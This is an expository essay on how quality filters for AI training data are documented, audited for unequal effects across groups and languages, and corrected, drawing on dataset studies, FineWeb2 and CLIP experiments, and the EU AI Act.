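Archivists have long had to decide what to keep. Jo and Gebru (2020) urged machine-learning researchers to learn from them, for example by considering whether to collect material at all and by adopting codes of ethics. In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) explain how this works in data curation, the management of data over its whole life.

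The stage closest to a quality filter is called "appraise and select". Curators follow a written appraisal policy to weigh the benefits and risks of keeping or discarding material. They also set a date to reconsider what they have kept. In such a policy, a team building a web filter might explain why its threshold is 3, which losses it accepts and when it will check them again.

Developers cannot supervise billions of pages as closely as archivists supervise their collections, but they can write a policy that covers a whole collection, and doing so would cost very little compared with training a model. The harder problem is that a filter deletes material without anyone looking at it, so the team can review that material later only if they keep it or a way to recover it.

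Bhardwaj and colleagues turned these ideas into a rubric of 19 elements for judging a dataset's documentation, and tested it on 25 datasets from NeurIPS. Six had no datasheet or similar document. The raters also had trouble agreeing, partly because the two fields use some words differently. An engineer may call data "reliable" if it is accurate and consistently available, while an archivist uses the word for a record that can stand for the facts it describes. For one dataset, three raters gave three different grades for reliability: none, partial and full.

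The share of ratings in dispute fell from 32% in the training round to 7% in the last round. Better definitions probably helped, but the raters were also gaining practice and, by then, discussing their disagreements. Greater agreement among trained raters does not show that an outsider would read the rubric the same way.

The team then applied a revised version with 18 elements to 30 more datasets, published between 2021 and 2023. *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) reports that every dataset met the minimum standard for explaining its purpose and that 93% of the ratings for data processing were passes, but that none of the datasets met the minimum standard for "context awareness".

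The rubric requires a dedicated positionality statement, in which authors reflect on how their own background shapes their work, so a paper that discussed its cultural assumptions under another heading could fail. The zero shows that none of the 30 teams followed this convention, but some may still have been aware of their perspective. The high score for data processing doesn't show that papers gave reasons for each step, since a paper can describe a step without justifying it.

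The median share of elements on which a dataset passed fell from 78% in 2021 to 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023, even as the conference tightened its requirements. With only ten datasets a year, this could be chance. A larger review, *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024), covered 238 papers and found no such decline in the share submitted with datasheets, which was 48% in 2021, 62% in 2022 and 53% in 2023. More than half the papers used data that someone else had collected, and the original filtering was often unclear. A team can therefore document its own filter carefully and still not know what an earlier filter removed.

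### More documents, few reasons

Recent evidence suggests that dataset makers supply documentation when they have to. NeurIPS made standard metadata mandatory for its dataset papers in 2025. According to *Croissant Baker* (2026), 426 of that year's 497 papers had a retrievable description in Croissant, a format that software can read. Among the 425 papers that gave a public address for their data, all but two had one.

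However, *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) points out that the conference's policies still emphasise descriptive metadata. This metadata makes a dataset easier to find and reuse, but it doesn't have to include the reason a threshold was chosen.

Documentation is much sparser where nobody checks it. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected records from Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They found that 71% of more than a million datasets had a card, the page that describes a dataset, but this figure includes any cards with no useful content. They also cite an earlier study of 11,682 popular datasets, in which only 3.5% of the cards described the source data and 6.8% had a section on bias and limitations. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of 1.9 million models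 on the platform name their training datasets in their metadata.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries in January 2026. They found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. OpenAI has since published one for GPT-6 Astra.

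Even a full summary may reveal little about quality filters. The official template's section on data processing covers how developers respect restrictions on text and data mining and how they remove illegal content, so a developer could probably complete it without mentioning a quality classifier. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) notes that developers must describe their filtering methods in separate model documentation, but the Act does not require them to publish it.

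Regulators may therefore learn more than the public. The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

There is less evidence that documentation changes what developers do. The studies above count documents, and none compares a filter before and after its makers had to explain it. The AI Act has had at least one practical effect. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote a notice in which the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said they had withdrawn these image generators partly to prepare for the Act. Withdrawing a model avoids future obligations but does not reveal how its developers filtered the data. The clearest case of a developer changing a filter is still DALL-E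 3, where OpenAI had measured the effects of its earlier filters.

### Errors in the labels

One weakness of measurement is that when software infers which group each item belongs to, its errors can shrink the measured gap between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size have pass rates of 40% and 30%, and the software assigns 20% of each group's items to the other group. Of the items labelled as the first group, 80% belong to it, so their pass rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 30% = 38%. The pass rate for items labelled as the second group is 32%, so the auditor measures a gap of 6 points instead of 10.

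Random errors of this kind make a real gap look smaller. Other errors can create the appearance of a gap where none exists, as when software mistakes lists of search terms for African American Language and a filter discards them as spam. People can check a sample of the labels to see how serious the problem is, if the sample includes items the filter discarded as well as items it kept.

### Closed filters and chosen categories

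Audits mostly examine filters that researchers can obtain, and nobody outside a company can measure how much its closed filter differs from those. A company could let outsiders run counts on its discarded data without releasing it. They could then calculate pass rates while copyrighted and private material stayed protected.

Auditors then have to decide which groups to count. Software that sorts faces into male and female cannot show how a filter treats people who are neither, and an audit by nationality may miss a gap between urban and rural people. These choices reflect a view of which inequalities matter, so an audit is value-laden in the same sense as a filter.

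Choosing which groups to test does not make an audit's numbers arbitrary, and the choice becomes a problem mainly when readers cannot see it. An auditor who tests 50 groups at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms even if the filter treats every group alike. A report that mentions only those groups would look like strong evidence of unequal treatment. Auditors can prevent this by publishing the list of groups before they run the filter and reporting the results for all of them.

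## Whether a corrected quality score would be neutral

When an audit shows that a filter discards one group's data more often than others', developers can balance the groups, give each group its own threshold, mix discarded data back in, replace the single score with several, or stop filtering for quality. Each change makes the selection more neutral in some sense, but someone still has to decide which data are worth having.

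### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

Suppose Groups A and B each supply 1,000 image-text pairs, and 600 of A's pairs and 400 of B's have usable captions. A perfect filter keeps exactly the usable pairs, so its pass rates are 60% for A and 40% for B. A developer who wants equal pass rates could keep 500 pairs from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw dataset | 600 usable, 400 unusable | 400 usable, 600 unusable |
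| Perfect filter keeps | 600 usable | 400 usable |
| Equal quota keeps | 500 usable | 400 usable, 100 unusable |

The quota discards 100 usable pairs from Group A and admits 100 unusable ones from Group B. It satisfies demographic parity, a fairness criterion that requires the two groups to have equal pass rates. The perfect filter satisfies equalized odds, which requires the two groups to have equal pass rates for usable pairs and also for unusable ones. The quota violates equalized odds because it keeps all of B's usable pairs but only 83% of A's.

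No useful filter can satisfy both standards here. If a filter keeps a share *u* of the usable pairs in each group and a share *v* of the unusable ones, its pass rates are 0.6*u* + 0.4*v* for Group A and 0.4*u* + 0.6*v* for Group B. These rates differ by 0.2 × (*u* − *v*), which is zero only if *u* equals *v*, and in that case the filter is no better than a random draw at finding usable captions.

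A developer who mainly wants equal numbers could collect another 500 pairs from Group B. If 40% of these are usable, the perfect filter keeps 600 pairs from each group. The pass rates are still unequal, and this approach works only if more pairs exist.

All this assumes that the definition of "usable" is right. Suppose the filter's makers counted a caption as usable only if it named visible objects, and 200 of Group B's rejected captions resemble the baker's "our Saturday loaf, the way my grandmother made it". If those 200 captions are in fact usable, Group B also has 600 usable pairs, and the supposedly perfect filter discards a third of them. Equalized odds can't be used to detect this mistake because it relies on the makers' definition. Demographic parity doesn't require a definition of "usable", but for the same reason it can't be used to distinguish a good filter from a random draw.

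### Choosing what to balance towards

*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests how far balanced data can reduce bias in CLIP models. It measures imbalance as the largest gap between a group's share of the data and its target share. If the target is half men and half women, and 80% of the images show men, the imbalance is 0.3.

The researchers let the curator set the target shares, because the right ones may depend on the context. For Turkish captions, a curator might aim to match Turkish speakers' share of the world's population, their share of internet users, or the number of English captions, and each target would produce a different "balanced" dataset.

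Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models, some on data in which they had balanced perceived gender and removed its correlation with occupation. Balancing made the models less likely to label random pictures "man" rather than "woman", even when only the last 10% of training used balanced data. Associations between gender and occupation changed more slowly. Balancing tended to improve image classification and worsen retrieval, although it slightly improved both in a newer type of model trained on quality-filtered data. The researchers conclude that balancing helps but is not enough to make a model behave fairly.

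The composition of the data seems to matter a great deal. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that how often each gender appears in images alongside particular words predicts 60% to 70% of the gender bias in models trained on that dataset. But much of a model's bias may come from elsewhere. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) compared texts in African American English with versions of the same texts in standard American English. The gap in accuracy persisted when the models read the text letter by letter, so the usual way of splitting words into tokens could not fully explain it. During training, the two versions of a text pushed a model's parameters in less similar directions than two unrelated standard English texts did. This could partly be a result of earlier filtering, since a model that has seen little of a dialect learns less easily from it. Equal pass rates for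 new data would not immediately undo that.

Developers can also balance the data that a filter itself learns from. *Not Safe for All* (2026) describes training a safety filter for image generators on equal amounts of text in six varieties of English, but calls collecting such data "practically infeasible" for marginalised dialects. An alternative, GroupDRO, divides an unbalanced collection into 12 groups, one for each combination of dialect and toxicity label. It draws from the groups equally often and trains the filter to reduce its error on whichever group it handles worst, so it aims at something close to equalized odds. This method still needs some examples from every dialect, and it depends on the judgement of whoever decided which texts are toxic.

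### A separate threshold for each language

A single threshold can remove a much larger share of pages in one language than in another. *FineWeb2* scored pages by how confidently its software identified their language. A threshold of 0.65 would have removed at least 70% of the pages labelled Swahili but no more than 2.5% of those labelled Russian. *FineWeb2* therefore set each language's threshold one standard deviation below its median score, within limits of 0.3 and 0.9, which gave 0.3 for Swahili and 0.9 for Russian.

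Even then, the Swahili threshold removed 64% of the pages, while the Russian one removed less than 5%. In tests with small models, strict filtering improved results for Swahili, probably because many of the pages labelled Swahili were in other languages. In this case, one group's raw data do seem to contain more unusable items.

The team also trained 207 small models to test ways of adapting its quality rules to nine languages. For each type of rule, the table gives a method's average rank among seven or eight alternatives, where 1 is best.

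| How the team set the thresholds | Punctuation and line length | Word length and non-letters | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 7.00 | 6.33 | 6.22 |
| Remove the same share of every language's web pages | 4.33 | 4.56 | 4.11 |
| Remove the same share of every language's Wikipedia | 3.56 | 3.22 | 4.00 |
| Best method for that type of rule | 3.00 | 3.22 | 2.22 |

Removing the same share of web pages in every language never gave the best results. Matching the removal rates on Wikipedia instead worked better and gave the best results once. This second method resembles equalized odds, since it treats Wikipedia as good text and tries to lose the same share of it in every language.

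However, Wikipedia's quality varies by language. Dagbani is a West African language with about a million native speakers, and its Wikipedia edition contained so much untranslated English that the team's automatic list of common Dagbani words included English ones. As a result, the filter kept large amounts of English and German text as Dagbani. After the team cleaned the edition and rebuilt the list, the filter removed more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani text. Changing the filter's threshold also cannot add variety that the data lacks. In 70% of the dataset's 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

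*Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) used relative thresholds with an educational score. A stricter version kept only pages that three classifiers all ranked in the top 30%. Across 13 languages, this kept 15.8% less text than FineWeb2's rules and raised final benchmark results by 7.2%. A looser version, which required the top 40%, kept 4.8% more text and still raised results by 4.6%.

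These scores all use FineWeb-Edu's idea of quality, though. Fifteen people followed its instructions to rate 511 English documents, and Ali and colleagues machine-translated the documents into 35 languages to choose and test the models that would grade pages. Keeping the same percentage of Irish pages as of Spanish pages would make the filter neutral in effect between the two languages, but it would still judge pages by a view of education developed for English-language pages.

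### Mixing discarded data back in

In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) use a CLIP model to select its own training data. The model first trains on the whole dataset, then scores every image-text pair. In the next round, the pairs with the top 30% of scores get twice the weight of the others. The model trains on this mixture, scores every pair again, and repeats the process for eight rounds.

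Without the mixing, a model that selects its own data can keep choosing examples of what it has already learned. Suppose a dataset contains many photographs of bread and few of yalıs, Turkish waterside houses. The model learns the word "bread" early, gives bread captions high scores, and so trains on more of them. It gives yalı captions low scores because it has not learned the word, and then trains on too few of them to learn it. If all the data stay in the mixture, the model continues to train on some yalı captions. It may then learn the word in a later round and start selecting them.

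The table gives results for models trained on about 11.5 million pairs, with the same amount of training for each.

| Training data | ImageNet | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Top 30% by OpenAI's CLIP | 7.3% | 17.3% |
| The same 30%, mixed with all pairs | 9.8% | 19.6% |
| Self-filtering with mixing | 9.6% | 19.2% |
| Final self-filtered mixture, used from the start | 9.9% | 19.7% |

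The average varied by about a point between runs, so the gains in the last column could be chance, but the ImageNet gains are too large for that. Filtered data alone did worst partly because the model saw each pair about 30 times. With an eighth of the training, the top 30% scored 15.8%, compared with 13.5% for the full dataset.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained four models in a row, each new one only on pairs chosen by the previous one, and saw no collapse. The average score rose from 13.5% to 15.6%, with smaller gains each time. Scores on rare subjects could still have fallen, and more rounds might have given a different result.

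Mixing also limits exclusion amplification. If selected pairs count twice, the ratio between two groups changes by

ratio after = ratio before × (1 + pass rate of first group) / (1 + pass rate of second group)

In the CLIP audit, filtering raised the surplus of male faces from 42.1% to 63.9%. With the same pass rates, mixing would raise it only to about 46%. A group whose pairs never pass the filter would lose 23% of its share of the data instead of disappearing.

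So mixing reduces unequal effects without requiring anyone to label people by group, but it still favours whatever the score favours. The researchers expect it to reduce the self-confirming tendency, not eliminate it, and also suggest different thresholds for different subgroups. How much extra weight to give the selected pairs is also a judgement. Evidence from German text points towards stricter selection. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that training repeatedly on small, strictly filtered sets worked better than training once on larger, less filtered ones, even after seven repetitions.

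### Several scores instead of one

Relying on a single measure of quality "limits data diversity" and often gives models uneven abilities, according to *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025). As an alternative, Idahl, Droste and colleagues trained small language models to describe each document by 18 properties, including its educational value, reasoning depth, commercial bias and the countries it concerns (*propella-1*, 2026). They also published descriptions of more than three billion documents.

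Publishing several scores gives developers more freedom than publishing one, because with a single score they can move the threshold but not change the ranking. With several, one developer could select practical instructions free of advertising, including the bakery's recipe, while another could select legal analysis. Several scores are therefore closer to neutral among purposes than any other correction that still ranks the data.

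Choosing the properties still involves value judgments. Idahl and colleagues removed candidate properties that had no distinct use, and wrote about 8,000 words of instructions for applying the rest. They tested their models by comparing the models' answers with those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. "Content quality" is still one of the 18 properties, with five grades for writing and presentation. The models can handle 57 languages, but the published descriptions cover only English and 14 other European languages, so a developer working in Yoruba has less to choose from.

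Many systems also combine the separate scores into one. *Meta-rater* (2025) describes doing this with a function chosen to improve a model's results on a validation set. *DataMan* (2025) describes asking language models for 14 quality criteria, then giving each document an overall score. It reports that a model trained on top-scoring documents beat one trained on 50% more text drawn at random. These methods may find better data for the chosen tests, but they still depend on a judgment about which tests matter.

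Taylor and colleagues argue against building a better universal aesthetic score. They prefer measures that describe a picture, such as how photorealistic it is, without judging whether it should look that way. The photography dataset behind the LAION predictor already had labels for 14 styles, such as motion blur and long exposure. Taylor and colleagues note that companies have little incentive to adopt such measures, since admitting that different models suit different uses makes it harder to advertise one as the best.

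Letting users choose the filter mostly helps people who train models, because nobody can put blurred photographs back into the training data of a finished image generator.

### Doing without a quality filter

A developer with a limited training budget has reason to filter for quality, even though not filtering would avoid the dispute by giving every group a pass rate of 100% and sparing everyone from having to define good data. Under the formula that sets a threshold from the harm each kind of error does, a threshold of zero is right only if keeping junk does no harm, which isn't true when the training budget is limited.

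The results on filtering are mixed. In *FineWeb2*, using no filter ranked last for all three types of rule, but in the self-filtering experiments, training on all the data eventually worked better than training on the filtered data alone. Wiedmann and colleagues found that their ratings did not improve on unfiltered data, but they say this result applies only to those ratings and that other methods, such as balancing the subjects covered, may help.

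Unfiltered data also favour whoever publishes most online, so leaving the data unfiltered is neutral in effect relative to the raw dataset, but not relative to the world's population. Doing so makes more sense for publishing data than for training a model. The FineWeb2 team released its collection as it was before they applied their quality rules, so others can apply different ones, although the team had already sorted it by language and removed duplicates.

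### Inclusion without consent

The repairs mostly assume that groups benefit from having more of their data in the training set. Taylor and colleagues question this, citing Anna Lauren Hoffmann's criticism of efforts to include marginalised people in technologies that harm them. The LAION predictor favoured pictures by independent artists, some of whom have since lost work to image generators. It also favoured pictures captioned as showing women, and people have used image generators to make sexual images of women without their consent. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows whether the commercial systems involved used LAION's data or predictor.

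The best reply is that the technology still affects people who are left out of the data. A moderation system trained on almost no African American English will still screen posts written in it, and will probably make more mistakes. An app that produces fake nudes can work from a photograph the abuser supplies, even if the woman was not in the training set.

This is a good argument for including groups, but it does not resolve an individual's objection. A photographer who never agreed to the use of her pictures gains nothing from her group having a fair pass rate. A developer would have to deal with consent separately, before scoring anything, and this could make the data narrower. Of the three sets of ratings behind the LAION predictor, only one had consent for both its images and its ratings, and it came from a small circle of AI enthusiasts.

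Balancing can also create a consent problem, because it requires group labels. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* describes software that assigned about 200 million labels for perceived gender and race to people in the images. These labels help researchers find bias, but those people did not agree to be classified, and someone could use the labels to single out a group.

### The curator's politics

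One could object that balancing lets curators make the data reflect the world they would like rather than the world as it is. If 80% of the pictures of engineers online show men, a curator who changes the share to 50% is making a political choice for everyone who uses the model. *CLIP the Bias* leaves the target shares to the curator, which gives this worry some support.

Defenders of balancing can reply that the original 80% is not a neutral record either. It depends on who posts pictures, who captions them, and what earlier filters removed, so it may match neither the profession nor the population. A curator can limit the correction to undoing changes that a filter made, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 2. The curator then needs no view of an ideal society, but still treats the unfiltered data as the right starting point.

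Some targets also have a defence that doesn't depend on politics. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues appeal to the principle of indifference, which holds that a model should not favour one answer when it has no relevant evidence. A picture of a teapot contains no evidence about gender, so almost anyone would agree that a model that labels it "man" has made an error.

The principle does not determine how many pictures of female engineers a dataset should contain. A curator has reason to match employment figures if the model is meant to estimate who holds the job today, but has reason to include equal numbers of women and men if it is meant to recognise a female engineer as readily as a male one.
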